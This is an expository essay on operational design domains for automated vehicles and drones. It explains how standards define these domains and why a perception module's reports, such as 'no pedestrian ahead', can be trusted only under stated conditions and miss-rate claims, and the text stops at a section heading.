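# Operational design domains as the conditions under which a machine's perceptual reports are trusted

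## Why a perception report is trusted only under certain conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. For a driverless taxi, it might be the mapped streets of one city, in dry weather, below a certain speed. Most writing on ODDs concerns road vehicles, with some on aircraft.

An ODD serves partly to limit where people rely on the machine's reports about its surroundings. Those reports come from a perception module, a learned component (usually a neural network) that turns sensor data into statements such as "no pedestrian ahead". Everything the vehicle does next, and any proof that it is safe, depends on these reports.

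### From an image to a proof

A hypothetical car drives down a city lane at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and its camera takes ten images a second. The perception module receives each image as a grid of numbers and outputs "pedestrian ahead" as either true or false, where "ahead" means standing in the lane within 20 metres. This output is a perception symbol, a discrete report that later software treats as a fact. The planner, which chooses the car's actions, receives the symbol but never the image. The car brakes hard if the symbol is true and keeps its speed if the symbol is false.

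A verifier is a program or proof method that shows a system meets a formal requirement, given stated assumptions. Here the requirement is that the car never hits a person standing in the lane. Suppose the car travels 5 metres in the half second before the brakes take effect, then slows by 5 metres per second every second. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes *v*²/2*a*, here another 10 metres, so the car needs 15 metres to stop. It moves one metre between images, so the first image inside the 20-metre range is taken at least 19 metres from the person. The symbol turns true, the car brakes, and it stops at least 4 metres short of the person. The verifier proves this for every possible timing.

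With a low sun behind the person, the image washes out, the module outputs "pedestrian ahead = false" for twenty images in a row, and after two seconds the car hits her.

There is no mistake in the proof. Write *P* for "a person stands in the lane within 20 metres" and *S* for "the symbol is true". The verifier proved this:

*If P implies S at every image, the car never hits the person.*

It proved the whole conditional and took the "if" part as given. The proof concerns *S*, whereas safety concerns *P*.

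*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) represents each run of a system as a pair of trajectories, one of true states and one of estimated states. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) replaces the perception module with a "perception contract", a simpler mathematical stand-in that gives a set of possible outputs for each true state. The set must contain whatever the real module outputs, and the control loop must stay safe when the contract replaces the module. The researchers can determine mathematically whether the loop stays safe, but whether the real module's outputs stay within the set depends on the environment in ways too complex to analyse, so they check that against recorded data. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises an earlier method for replacing the vision system with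 a simple surrogate without a formal guarantee linking actual perception errors to safety.

Not every missed object matters. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) feeds a planner hypothetical objects to find where one unseen object would change its action, then checks only the image regions relevant to the decision. This narrows the premise a good deal, but a second, "reference" detector does the checking, so the guarantee still depends on a detector's output.

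People have died because a vehicle's perception system misrepresented what was on the road. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), several sensors had detected her, but the perception system never assigned her one consistent class, so the vehicle could not predict her path. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) surveyed fatal collisions involving automated vehicles and found that they repeatedly involved missed obstacles.

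### What ties a symbol to a person

The general version of this problem is older than automated cars. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols that a computer manipulates purely by their shape could mean anything, except to the humans who read them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every word leads only to more words. He proposed attaching the elementary symbols to learned detectors that pick out objects from sensory input, and suggested neural networks as the detectors. Compound symbols would then inherit the connection, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra from the description "horse with stripes". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was addressing only symbolic AI and that his solution combined symbols with neural networks.

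The invented car is roughly such a hybrid. Harnad wanted symbols with intrinsic meaning, but he granted in a footnote that a machine that only has to perform well can do without it. For a car, it is enough to define grounding more narrowly as whatever makes the use of a symbol depend on the thing it should stand for. In the example, grounding is the chain from the light around a person, through the camera and the network, to the value "true".

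In Harnad's sketch, the network learns to separate a category from "the sample of confusable alternatives it has encountered", and it resolves the confusion only provisionally. This matters a lot for safety, because a network that has learned to tell pedestrians from lampposts in clear light may fail on the same pedestrians in glare.

### Why nobody can prove the detector correct

Proving that the perception module is correct would remove the need to assume it. *The missing link* (2021) separates the perception task, a function *T* that gives the true answer for every input, from the component *C* that approximates it. To prove that *C* matches *T*, someone has to write *T* down.

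*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) shows how hard it is to define a pedestrian. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But that description excludes a pedestrian who is sitting in a wheelchair, missing an arm, with their head hidden behind another object. "Less than eight feet tall" is too broad, since it includes dustbins. Formal logic doesn't help, because the formula then contains terms like "Leg" and "Torso", which are just as hard to define over an array of pixels, much as Harnad's dictionary defines words only by other words.

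*CAMUS* (2019) identifies an even earlier problem, which is stating what to prove. Any grid of numbers of the right size is technically an image, but few such grids depict plausible scenes, and nobody can formally describe which ones do. Nor can anyone state "all pedestrians were detected" about an image without first knowing where the pedestrians are. *CAMUS* proposes including a simulator in the proof, because a simulator has an explicit setting for "pedestrian". This makes theorems possible, but they apply only to simulated pedestrians. *VERIFAI* (2019) calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible" and specifies the behaviour of the whole system instead. That seems a sensible way to look for failures, but it leaves the detector without a specification of its own.

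Engineers have examples instead of a definition. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an implicit, mathematically imprecise specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* rejects training data as a substitute for a specification. A specification constrains the output for every input it covers, possibly infinitely many, while a training set contains only the cases somebody collected. It tends to include few of the rare dangerous cases and can go out of date as road conditions change. Only about half of the verification and testing methods recommended in ISO 26262, a safety standard for automotive software, still apply to a component with no specification, even if people can interpret how it works.

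Engineers can specify "obstacle within 10 metres" precisely and program a detector for it using radar or lidar (ranging by laser). A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, and the 2018 analysis would require this approach where it is good enough. Sometimes it isn't good enough. People move less predictably than objects that only obey simple physics, so a planner does better if it also has the category "pedestrian".

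### The same symbol in daylight and in glare

The evidence for the premise "*P* implies *S*" comes from particular conditions. Suppose engineers test the invented module on 100,000 images, each with a person in range. Of these, 99,000 show ordinary daylight, and the module misses one person in a thousand, or 99 in all. The other 1,000 show strong glare, and the module outputs "false" for every one. The overall miss rate is 1.1%, which describes neither condition. The glare images make up 1% of the total but account for 91% of the misses, and excluding them lowers the miss rate to 0.1%.

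In this glare the module would output "false" whether or not a person was there, so the output carries no information. Yet the planner could rely on the same value a minute earlier, and nothing in the value shows that this has changed. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways an object detector goes wrong: it misses an object, reports one that isn't there, picks the wrong class or gets the size wrong. The car can't directly detect any of these errors during operation, because it can't compare the detector's output with the truth about whether an object exists.

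Real figures are less stark than the invented ones. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested driving models on 688 scenes under several kinds of camera degradation. The models' planned paths led to a collision in 16.1% of scenes with clean images and 20.9% with strong, sustained glare. The position of the glare seems to matter as much as its presence. At a moderate strength, the collision rate was 19.9% with the placement labelled "on" and 15.7% with the placement labelled "off", slightly below the clean result. Glare probably raises the rate when it covers the hazard. Fog raised the rate to 20.2%, while rain at the same severity setting raised it only to 16.6%. These rates are for planned paths, so they are only indirect evidence about a pedestrian symbol, but they suggest that "bad weather" is too coarse a category.

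Engineers write such limits down in the ODD. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, uses nearly the same example. If a vehicle's cameras work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, its ODD should include the lighting conditions. The makers then have to show that the vehicle drives safely inside the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. For the invented car, the premise narrows from "*P* implies *S*" to "inside the ODD, *P* implies *S*", which has some chance of being true.

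The claim that a symbol can be trusted inside the ODD could mean that it is never wrong there, rarely wrong, or wrong only in ways that do no harm. Cheng and colleagues warn that for complex systems the ODD is often incompletely formalised and only implicit in the collected data, which makes the claim hard to state. A running system also needs a way to tell whether current conditions lie within the ODD. If the car judges this from the same camera it uses to detect pedestrians, the glare that hides a pedestrian may also spoil that judgement.

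### Who has to notice

The answer to the membership question depends on how much of the driving the machine does. The usual scale comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering society's standard that runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automated driving with no ODD limits. Three levels matter for later cases:

- Level 2, partial driving automation, is a form of driver assistance. The feature steers and controls speed, but there are events it cannot recognise or respond to, so the driver has to supervise throughout. In the words of NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road-safety regulator, "you drive, you monitor".
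- Level 3, conditional driving automation, is the first level of automated driving proper. The system does all the driving within its ODD. The person can stop supervising but has to be ready to take over when the system requests it.
- Level 4, high driving automation, needs no such person. If the vehicle is about to leave its ODD and nobody takes over, the system brings it to a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, uses Waymo's cars as the current example.

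An automation level describes how the manufacturer has divided the work between person and machine, not how good the perception module is. Who catches a perception error depends on the level. At Level 2, a human independently watches the same road. At Levels 3 and 4, under SAE International's definitions, the system itself must monitor the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) and prevent operation outside them.

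Human supervision doesn't solve the problem, as an American investigation of Tesla shows. Tesla labels its Full Self-Driving feature (FSD) a partial driving automation system, and FSD relies on cameras alone. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counted nine incidents. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In a further group of crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an updated system for detecting degraded cameras might have affected three of the nine incidents.

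Nine incidents among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles cannot give a failure rate, and NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. But the agency's concern covers both questions above: that the cameras performed much worse in glare, and that the car did not recognise this in time. The case was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

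## How the standards define and describe an operational design domain

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE International's J3016, which also sets out the automation levels. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

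### A statement of intent

J3016 defines an ODD as the conditions in which a feature is "specifically designed to function". This describes what the engineers intended, and the feature can still function badly in those conditions. J3016 sets no maximum error rate for a detector inside its ODD. SAE International calls the document a convention that "imposes no requirements".

Most limits of an ODD reflect what the system can do, but a footnote in J3016 also allows limits set for business reasons, such as revenue potential and risk management. A "daylight only" limit might mean that the detector fails at night, or just that a night service wouldn't be profitable.

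Later documents often contain a stronger claim. *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft standard on ODDs from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes the ODD in its introduction as the conditions in which a system "can perform" the driving task safely. ASAM's *OpenODD*, a concept paper from an association of carmakers and their suppliers, likewise refers to where a vehicle "can drive safely", although a later passage refers only to "intended" capability. An intended capability is not enough to support the premise "inside the ODD, *P* implies *S*", which requires an actual ability.

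Under the definition, an ODD also belongs to a particular system or feature. Each feature has exactly one ODD, so a car with cruise control, a traffic-jam feature and automated valet parking has three. An ODD can include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them meet their criteria at once. A car on the right street at the right speed in dry weather is still outside a daylight-only ODD after dark.

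Some ODDs are very simple. J3016 gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stays on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Driverless airport shuttles have run for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. Their builders removed most of the difficulty by making the surroundings fit the machine, which a driverless taxi company can't do with a city.

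ASAM quotes the definition from both the 2018 and 2021 editions of J3016, and the wording is identical. The 2021 edition has a technically equivalent counterpart, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the standards catalogue lists as due for revision. The retailer Nimonik lists a newer edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), as the current revision, dated 20 September 2026. It has 52 pages, up from 41, and its summary uses new wording for Level 5, describing it as automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive. The work on ODDs discussed below builds on the text that preceded the 2026 edition.

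### The ISO list of conditions

J3016 mentions road types, weather, lighting and so on, but gives no systematic list. ISO published one in August 2023, in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known by its number, ISO 34503. It took its taxonomy from PAS 1883, a specification that the British Standards Institution (BSI) issued in 2020. Each entry is an ODD attribute, meaning one variable that engineers can use to state an ODD. The 2022 draft sorts the attributes into three branches, which the published edition keeps:

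- Scenery elements stay in one place. They include zones, junctions, road geometry, lanes, signs, road surfaces and temporary structures.
- Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles and light. Data connectivity is here too, a little oddly.
- Dynamic elements move. They include other traffic and the automated vehicle itself, whose speed is one of the attributes.

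A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery, because its location doesn't change even though its state does.

The ODD of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature, shows how the branches work in a commercial system. Shakeri (2024) summarises it in *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles*, a talk from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The scenery conditions limit Drive Pilot to stretches of the Autobahn with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels. The conditions on dynamic elements are heavy traffic and a speed of at most 60 km/h. The system asks the driver to take over in heavy rain, snowstorms, heavy fog or adverse traffic, and at construction sites.

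"Heavy rain" could mean many things, so ISO wants the person who writes the ODD to supply an objective measure for every attribute. Its draft defines light rain as less than 2.5 millimetres per hour. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, quotes a different rule from one ODD language, which defines light rain as a rain rate below two with a droplet size below one but gives no units. If that rate is also in millimetres per hour, a shower at 2.2 is light rain under ISO's draft but not under this rule.

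The taxonomy is a hierarchy, and in the draft, anyone who names a broad attribute also accepts everything listed beneath it. An ODD that includes "rainfall" therefore includes the heaviest rainfall in the taxonomy, so a manufacturer whose car can handle only light rain has to write "light rain". This seems a good rule, because a manufacturer that writes a vague ODD promises more.

An ODD in the ISO format can contain inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. Conditional statements are useful because attributes interact. In the draft's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Neither 60 km/h nor rain alone takes the vehicle outside its ODD, but driving at 60 km/h in rain does. Engineers can't express this by giving each attribute its own range.

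A manufacturer might write an ODD to describe what its system can handle, while a city council might include one in a contract to describe what it wants to buy. The two documents could have the same format and even the same numbers, but only the manufacturer's describes an existing machine. ISO asks developers to compare the two before deployment.

### Current conditions, boundaries and exits

ISO also uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions that a system may meet where its operator deploys it. For a taxi designed for dry weather but deployed in a rainy city, these conditions include rain. According to the draft, no practical ODD definition will cover everything in the target domain.

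The "current operational domain" is the set of conditions that exist "presently in the immediate vicinity" of the system, according to the published definition, which Shakeri quotes in his talk. The definition refers to the actual surroundings, so if the sun is shining straight into the camera, glare is one of the current conditions even if nothing on board registers it. Membership means that the current conditions lie inside the ODD, so the vehicle can also be wrong about membership.

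ISO calls for an objective boundary between conditions inside and outside the ODD but lets the manufacturer choose where to put it. The boundary can include time, as in the draft's example of an ODD that permits up to two minutes of heavy rain. Time matters even for attributes that look purely numerical. Suppose an ODD permits "rain below 2.5 mm per hour", and rain falls at 20 mm per hour for three minutes in an otherwise dry hour. Averaged over the hour, the rate is 1 mm per hour, which is light rain, but averaged over the three minutes, it is eight times the limit. Without an averaging period, the ODD doesn't determine whether this rain is permitted.

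The standards disagree about what counts as leaving an ODD. For ASAM, a vehicle has exited its ODD whenever actual conditions are outside it. SAE International explains in a note to its definition that brief changes don't necessarily amount to an exit, because the automated driving system determines when a change calls for fallback, meaning a handover to the person or a move to a minimal risk condition. Its example is a Level 3 highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines disappear for a short stretch, the feature continues by using a digital map or following the car in front. When they later disappear for longer, it asks the person to take over.

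This is sensible behaviour for a car but makes an awkward definition. If an exit occurs only when the system determines that conditions call for fallback, a system that can't recognise glare never exits its ODD because of glare. The draft ISO approach gives the same tolerance without this problem by writing time into the boundary. An engineer could write "lane lines visible, with gaps of at most five seconds". The highway feature could then drive through the short stretch without leaving its ODD, and a longer gap would be an exit whether or not the system detected it.

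The scope statement of the standard's 2022 draft excludes requirements for monitoring ODD attributes, and ISO kept the exclusion in the published edition. Yet a clause in the body of the draft requires an automated driving system to perceive its surroundings and know the values of its ODD attributes in near real time, so that it can compare current conditions with the ODD. The system must also predict that it is approaching an ODD boundary early enough to act. During trials, a safety operator or a dispatcher may do the monitoring instead.

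The two passages are barely compatible. The draft requires the car to determine how hard it is raining, but sets no limit on how often the car may be wrong. Developers have to find that limit somewhere else, and it is a large part of the safety argument for a perception report whose reliability depends on whether the car is inside its operational design domain.

### Turning the text into software

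Simulators and onboard computers need a more exact description of an ODD than a paragraph of prose. ASAM's concept paper proposes a language for this, also called OpenODD. The language would supply the grammar and take the attributes from an outside source, such as the BSI or ISO taxonomy. ASAM wants both people and machines to be able to read the result, and every attribute to be measurable. According to Shakeri's talk, ASAM was still developing the language in April 2024, with separate work on a data model, the language itself and a database.

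With a machine-readable ODD, a test engineer could automatically check whether a simulated scenario lies inside it. A data scientist could compare two versions of the ODD and find which scenarios the new one adds. ASAM also lists a development engineer's need for clear criteria for detecting, while the vehicle is running, that it is unintentionally leaving the ODD. OpenODD could supply the criteria, but the vehicle would still need a way to measure the ODD's attributes.

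Torens and colleagues, working at DLR and Clausthal University of Technology, built a full chain from an ODD to a running check. Their case was a drone that uses a camera and a learned detector to find people on a landing spot. They defined the detector's ODD with four attributes:

- flight altitude between 20 and 50 metres
- flight speed between 0 and 10 metres per second
- pitch angle between −10 and +10 degrees
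- roll angle between −10 and +10 degrees

The ranges come from the conditions under which the team recorded the training data. Above 50 metres people look too small in the image, and below 20 metres they look too big. High speed can blur the picture, and a tilted aircraft changes the perspective. The numbers in this ODD can be traced to what the detector has learned, which is more than the J3016 definition requires.

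The team enters these limits in a graphical modelling tool, which exports them as a structured text file. A program then translates each upper or lower limit into a "trigger" in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. If the altitude in a flight log rises to 55 metres, a trigger fires and the monitor reports a violation. The team tested the approach on logs from real drone flights and from simulated flights in which a detector looked for other aircraft. The team aims to run the same monitor in flight.

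Translating the limits is probably easier than sensing whether the vehicle is within them. Torens and colleagues point out that an ODD can distinguish cobblestones from concrete even though a sensor may struggle to do so. Rules like the one for light rain define a descriptive term through sensor readings, which helps only if the vehicle carries a suitable sensor. The team's drone example avoids this difficulty because a drone's flight computer already tracks altitude, speed, pitch and roll. The example leaves out time of day and image brightness, which the team names as further properties an ODD would contain, so a monitor with only these four limits would not flag a flight at midnight.

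### Two domains in aviation

The drone's ODD is defined for its detector, whereas an ODD in J3016 is defined for a driving system or feature. Torens and colleagues follow the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which borrowed the term from the car industry and then divided it into two concepts. In their account of EASA's concept papers, the *operational domain* is the set of conditions in which the whole system can operate safely, and it depends on factors such as the aircraft's flight performance. The ODD is the set of conditions in which the learned component can operate safely, and its limits come from that component, its training data and its performance in validation.

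Ideally, the aircraft's operational domain and the learned component's ODD match, and the aircraft can use the component wherever it can fly. If they don't match, the ODD is the smaller set. For example, an aircraft might be able to fly safely by day and night while its person detector works only by day. At dusk, the aircraft is still inside its operational domain but has left the detector's ODD, so it needs to stop relying on the detector but doesn't necessarily need to land.

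For questions about perception, giving the detector its own ODD works better than the automotive practice of defining one ODD for a whole driving feature. A feature-wide ODD mixes conditions relevant to the camera with conditions relevant to the brakes, the map or the business plan. A separate ODD lets engineers state the conditions under which a report such as "no pedestrian ahead" is supposed to hold. They can also deliberately narrow those conditions so that they can train the detector more thoroughly for the ones that remain.

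The automotive documents use "operational domain" differently from EASA. ASAM uses it for the actual conditions, as opposed to those the designers planned for, so a vehicle can be in an operational domain that is outside its ODD and dangerous. Under EASA's definition, the operational domain is always safe for the system as a whole. An engineer who moves from drones to cars could easily misread a safety document because of this difference.

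### What the taxonomy classifies

In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, a second DLR work on the muddled terminology, Shakeri (2024) argues that "ODD taxonomy" is a misnomer. An ODD belongs to one specific vehicle system and changes whenever engineers alter its sensors or make a different design decision, while ISO 34503 stays the same. In his view, ISO and BSI have classified the conditions that any vehicle might meet, and each ODD is a selection from these. He also objects that J3016 leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined and never relates the ODD to the wider set of conditions around it.

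He makes the relation exact with some simple set theory. List the attributes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, and let *D*₁ to *D*ₙ be the sets of values that each can take. The operational domain is then every possible combination of values:

*OD* = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ

In a small example, road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and "pedestrian present" can be true or false, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. An ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes that must all hold, such as "road type = motorway" and "pedestrian present = false". The ODD is the set of combinations that satisfy the list, in this case one of the six. Shakeri separates the specification from the ODD because a finite list of statements can describe infinitely many combinations, for example when speed is an attribute.

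Writing the statements as formulas exposes gaps in ordinary language. Shakeri's example in words allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but his formula requires a speed of less than 60, which excludes a car travelling at exactly 60. The difference hardly matters for safety, but somebody has to settle it before a computer can check the rule.

ISO already partly concedes the substance of the objection, since its scope statement describes a taxonomy of operating conditions that "enable the definition" of an ODD. The objection still matters because the name encourages a mistake. Someone who fills in every row of the ISO list may feel that they have described their system, but the list is the same for every system, and which rows matter depends on the sensors. The angle of the sun is critical for a car that relies on cameras, while a system that works equally well in smoke doesn't need to mention smoke.

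Shakeri's formalism has a weakness on the central question of whether the vehicle is within its ODD. ISO defines the current operational domain as the conditions that exist around the vehicle, but Shakeri builds it from the attribute values that the vehicle has *measured*, and defines ODD monitoring as checking whether those values satisfy the specification.

Shakeri gives the example of an ODD consisting of motorways without pedestrians. If a person walks onto the motorway and the vehicle's detector misses them, the measured values are "motorway" and "no pedestrian". The specification therefore evaluates to true, and the monitor reports that the vehicle is inside its ODD, although under ISO's definition it has left. The pedestrian attribute is itself a perception symbol, so the monitor can be no more reliable than the detector that supplies it. Shakeri acknowledges that measurement needs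 much more work, including ways to protect vehicles against measurement error.

### Attributes that nobody mentioned

ASAM reports a comment in PAS 1883 that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, but ASAM wants each ODD to be complete relative to the list it uses, with every attribute either inside or outside the boundary. This requires a default rule for attributes that the author doesn't mention. A permissive rule allows all values of those attributes, while a restrictive rule allows only those the author explicitly includes.

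Shakeri adopts what he calls the permissive assumption: if a specification doesn't mention road types, the system can operate on all of them. But people omit attributes for different reasons. The engineers may have left out smoke because their sensors work well in it, because the vehicle can't detect it, or because nobody thought of it. Under the permissive assumption, the vehicle is allowed to drive through smoke in all three cases.

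### A worked example

We can now write an ODD for the pedestrian detector in the invented car from the previous section. The figures are also invented, except for the ISO limit on light rain.

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Mapped city streets |
| Scenery | Temporary structures | No roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | Below 2.5 mm per hour, averaged over one minute |
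| Environmental conditions | Height of the sun | At least 15 degrees above the horizon |
| Environmental conditions | Visibility | At least 200 metres |
| Dynamic elements | Speed of the car | At most 10 metres per second |

On a dry June day at noon, the car drives down a mapped street at 9 metres per second. The sun is high, the air is clear and there are no roadworks. All six attributes have permitted values, so the car is inside the ODD. This means the engineers designed the detector for these conditions, but it doesn't establish how often the detector will miss someone.

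That evening the car returns along the same street with the sun 5 degrees above the horizon. Five attributes still have permitted values, but the sun's height doesn't, so the car is outside its operational design domain. These are the conditions in which the washed-out image hid the pedestrian. The car would also be outside the domain if it were driving the other way, with the sun behind it and a clear image, because the table limits the sun's height but not the camera's direction. This makes the boundary simpler to check, but it also rules out some driving that would have been fine.

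A car is driving slowly down a mapped street with no roadworks at noon in March. Light snow is falling, visibility is 300 metres, and the sun is 35 degrees above the horizon behind thin cloud. These conditions satisfy all six rows, including the rainfall row, because no rain is falling. Is the car inside its ODD?

The table doesn't settle whether the car is inside its operational design domain, because it has no row for snowfall, which is a separate attribute from rainfall in the ISO taxonomy. ISO's rule about broad attributes would include snow only if the table had named the broader attribute "weather". Under the permissive rule, the car is inside the domain and would still be inside it in much heavier snow, as long as visibility stayed above 200 metres. An engineer who limited the detector to light rain almost certainly didn't intend that.

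The restrictive rule puts the snowy street outside the ODD, which seems safer, but the table doesn't mention pedestrians either. Because ISO lists other road users as a separate attribute, the rule, read strictly, would also put every street with a pedestrian on it outside the ODD of a pedestrian detector. To use this rule, the engineers would have to go through the whole taxonomy and explicitly include everything the car needs to be able to handle. This is a lot of work, but it would force them to consider snow.

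They could instead add a row that reads "Snowfall: none". That would settle the March case, but after an April shower a wet road might reflect sunlight into the camera even when the sun is high, and the table has no row for the road surface.

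## What an operational design domain claims about a perception symbol

To use the invented car's table in a proof, someone has to add a claim about how often the detector is right. The strongest such claim is the narrowed premise "inside the ODD, *P* implies *S*", meaning that whenever a person is in range (*P*) there, the symbol is true (*S*). Real detectors aren't that good, so engineers usually have to use a weaker claim, and which one they choose matters a lot.

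### Three strengths of claim

Write *e* for one condition inside the ODD, such as clear daylight or low sun. Let *m*(*e*) be the miss rate in that condition, meaning the share of images with a person in range for which the symbol is false. Let ε be the highest miss rate that anyone is prepared to accept. The claim could then be any of these:

- The symbol is always right. For every *e* in the ODD and every image taken in it, *P* implies *S*.
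- The miss rate is low in every condition. For every *e* in the ODD, *m*(*e*) ≤ ε.
- The miss rate is low on average. The sum of *w*(*e*) × *m*(*e*) over the ODD is at most ε, where *w*(*e*) is the share of images that come from condition *e*.

A detector that is always right has a low miss rate in every condition, and any detector with a low miss rate in every condition has a low average miss rate. But a detector with a low average can still miss often in some conditions, and one with a low miss rate in every condition can still sometimes be wrong.

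Suppose the engineers had left the sun's height out of the table, so that low sun lies inside the ODD. The detector might then perform like this:

| Condition | Share of images | Miss rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| Low sun | 1% | 0.2 | 0.00200 |
| Whole ODD | 100% | | 0.00299 |

If ε is 0.005, the detector easily meets the average claim, but at low sun it misses the person in one image out of five, which is 40 times the limit.

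The average also depends on how often each condition occurs, which the ODD doesn't state. Suppose the operator moves the car to an early-evening shift, where 20% of the images have a low sun. The average becomes 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.041, about eight times the limit, even though the detector and the ODD are unchanged and the car has stayed inside its ODD.

The safety literature explicitly moves from the strongest claim to the weakest. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, first writes the requirement as a formula that covers every input satisfying the assumptions. He grants that nobody can prove this in practice, so he replaces it with an average weighted by how likely each input is within the ODD. But nobody fully knows those likelihoods for a task as complex as driving, so testers count failures among the inputs they have collected and treat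 each input as equally likely. The result is only as representative as the collected inputs.

It's easy to define one claim about a perception system and test another. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) studies an aircraft that lands by camera. Its safety theorem requires the vision system's output to stay inside a perception contract in every permitted environment. The evidence for this is an average, with the output falling inside the contract for 92.4% of about 40,000 simulated samples. In 30 further simulated landings, the aircraft always met the safety requirement, but it once left the region that, according to the proof, it would stay in.

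Real detectors show the same masking as the invented one. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, ran an object detector on 10,000 road images and sorted the results by weather and time of day. The detector found 65.3% of people overall, 65.0% in clear daylight and 58.1% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22 people. That sample is too small for a precise rate, but a detector that found 65% of people in such fog would very rarely find so few, unless the 22 came from a handful of images.

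*CUBICS* keeps a separate estimate for each situation and measures its uncertainty. This seems clearly better than one pooled figure, but it needs far more data. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 independent images without a miss. An ODD with six attributes, each divided into three bands, has 729 combinations, so testing them all to this standard would take about 2.2 million images. Many combinations will be rare. The *CUBICS* test data contained only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed.

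A perception symbol's miss rate depends on how finely engineers divide the ODD. It might look acceptable for "low sun" but be far too high for "low sun on a wet road". At the extreme, each condition is a single image. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. Its miss rate on a single image is therefore 0 or 1, and a miss rate of 0.2 at low sun means that it fails on the same one in five images every time. A low miss rate in every single-image condition would mean that the symbol is always right.

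### From single images to whole encounters

The car can still stop in time if the module misses the person in some images. When the module reports her in the first image within range, the invented car stops at least 4 metres short of her. Each missed image reduces that distance by one metre, so the car still stops at least 1 metre short if the module misses her in the first three images and reports her in every later one. The verifier could therefore replace "*P* implies *S* at every image" with a weaker premise about runs of images. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of 104 papers, cites a proof with a similar premise, that at most *k* measurements go missing in any window of length *m*.

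A miss rate per image can't establish a premise like this, because misses tend to come together. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. It examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. It may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. If each image is an independent trial with a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of seven or more misses is

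Σ C(12, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(12−*i*), for *i* from 7 to 12,

which is about 0.00005, comfortably within the target.

Suppose the light is bad in one taxi operation out of ten, and the detector misses every image in that operation and none in the other nine. The average miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the system fails in one operation out of ten, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, and wants engineers to verify the finished component against all of them on realistic, correlated data. The target per taxi operation is one of those requirements, and engineers have to check it directly because the average miss rate per image doesn't guarantee it.

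Another option is to make the claim about whole journeys from the start. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds perception error throughout a run with a chosen probability. The crude method is to divide the permitted failure probability among the time steps. If a 1% chance of failure is allowed over 200 steps, each step is allowed only 0.005%, and the resulting bounds are often too loose to be useful. Geng and colleagues instead calibrate on whole recorded runs and allow a different error bound in each region of the vehicle's state because, for example, a camera may blur at high speed. The result still holds only for new runs that resemble the recorded ones.

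### The claim as a contract

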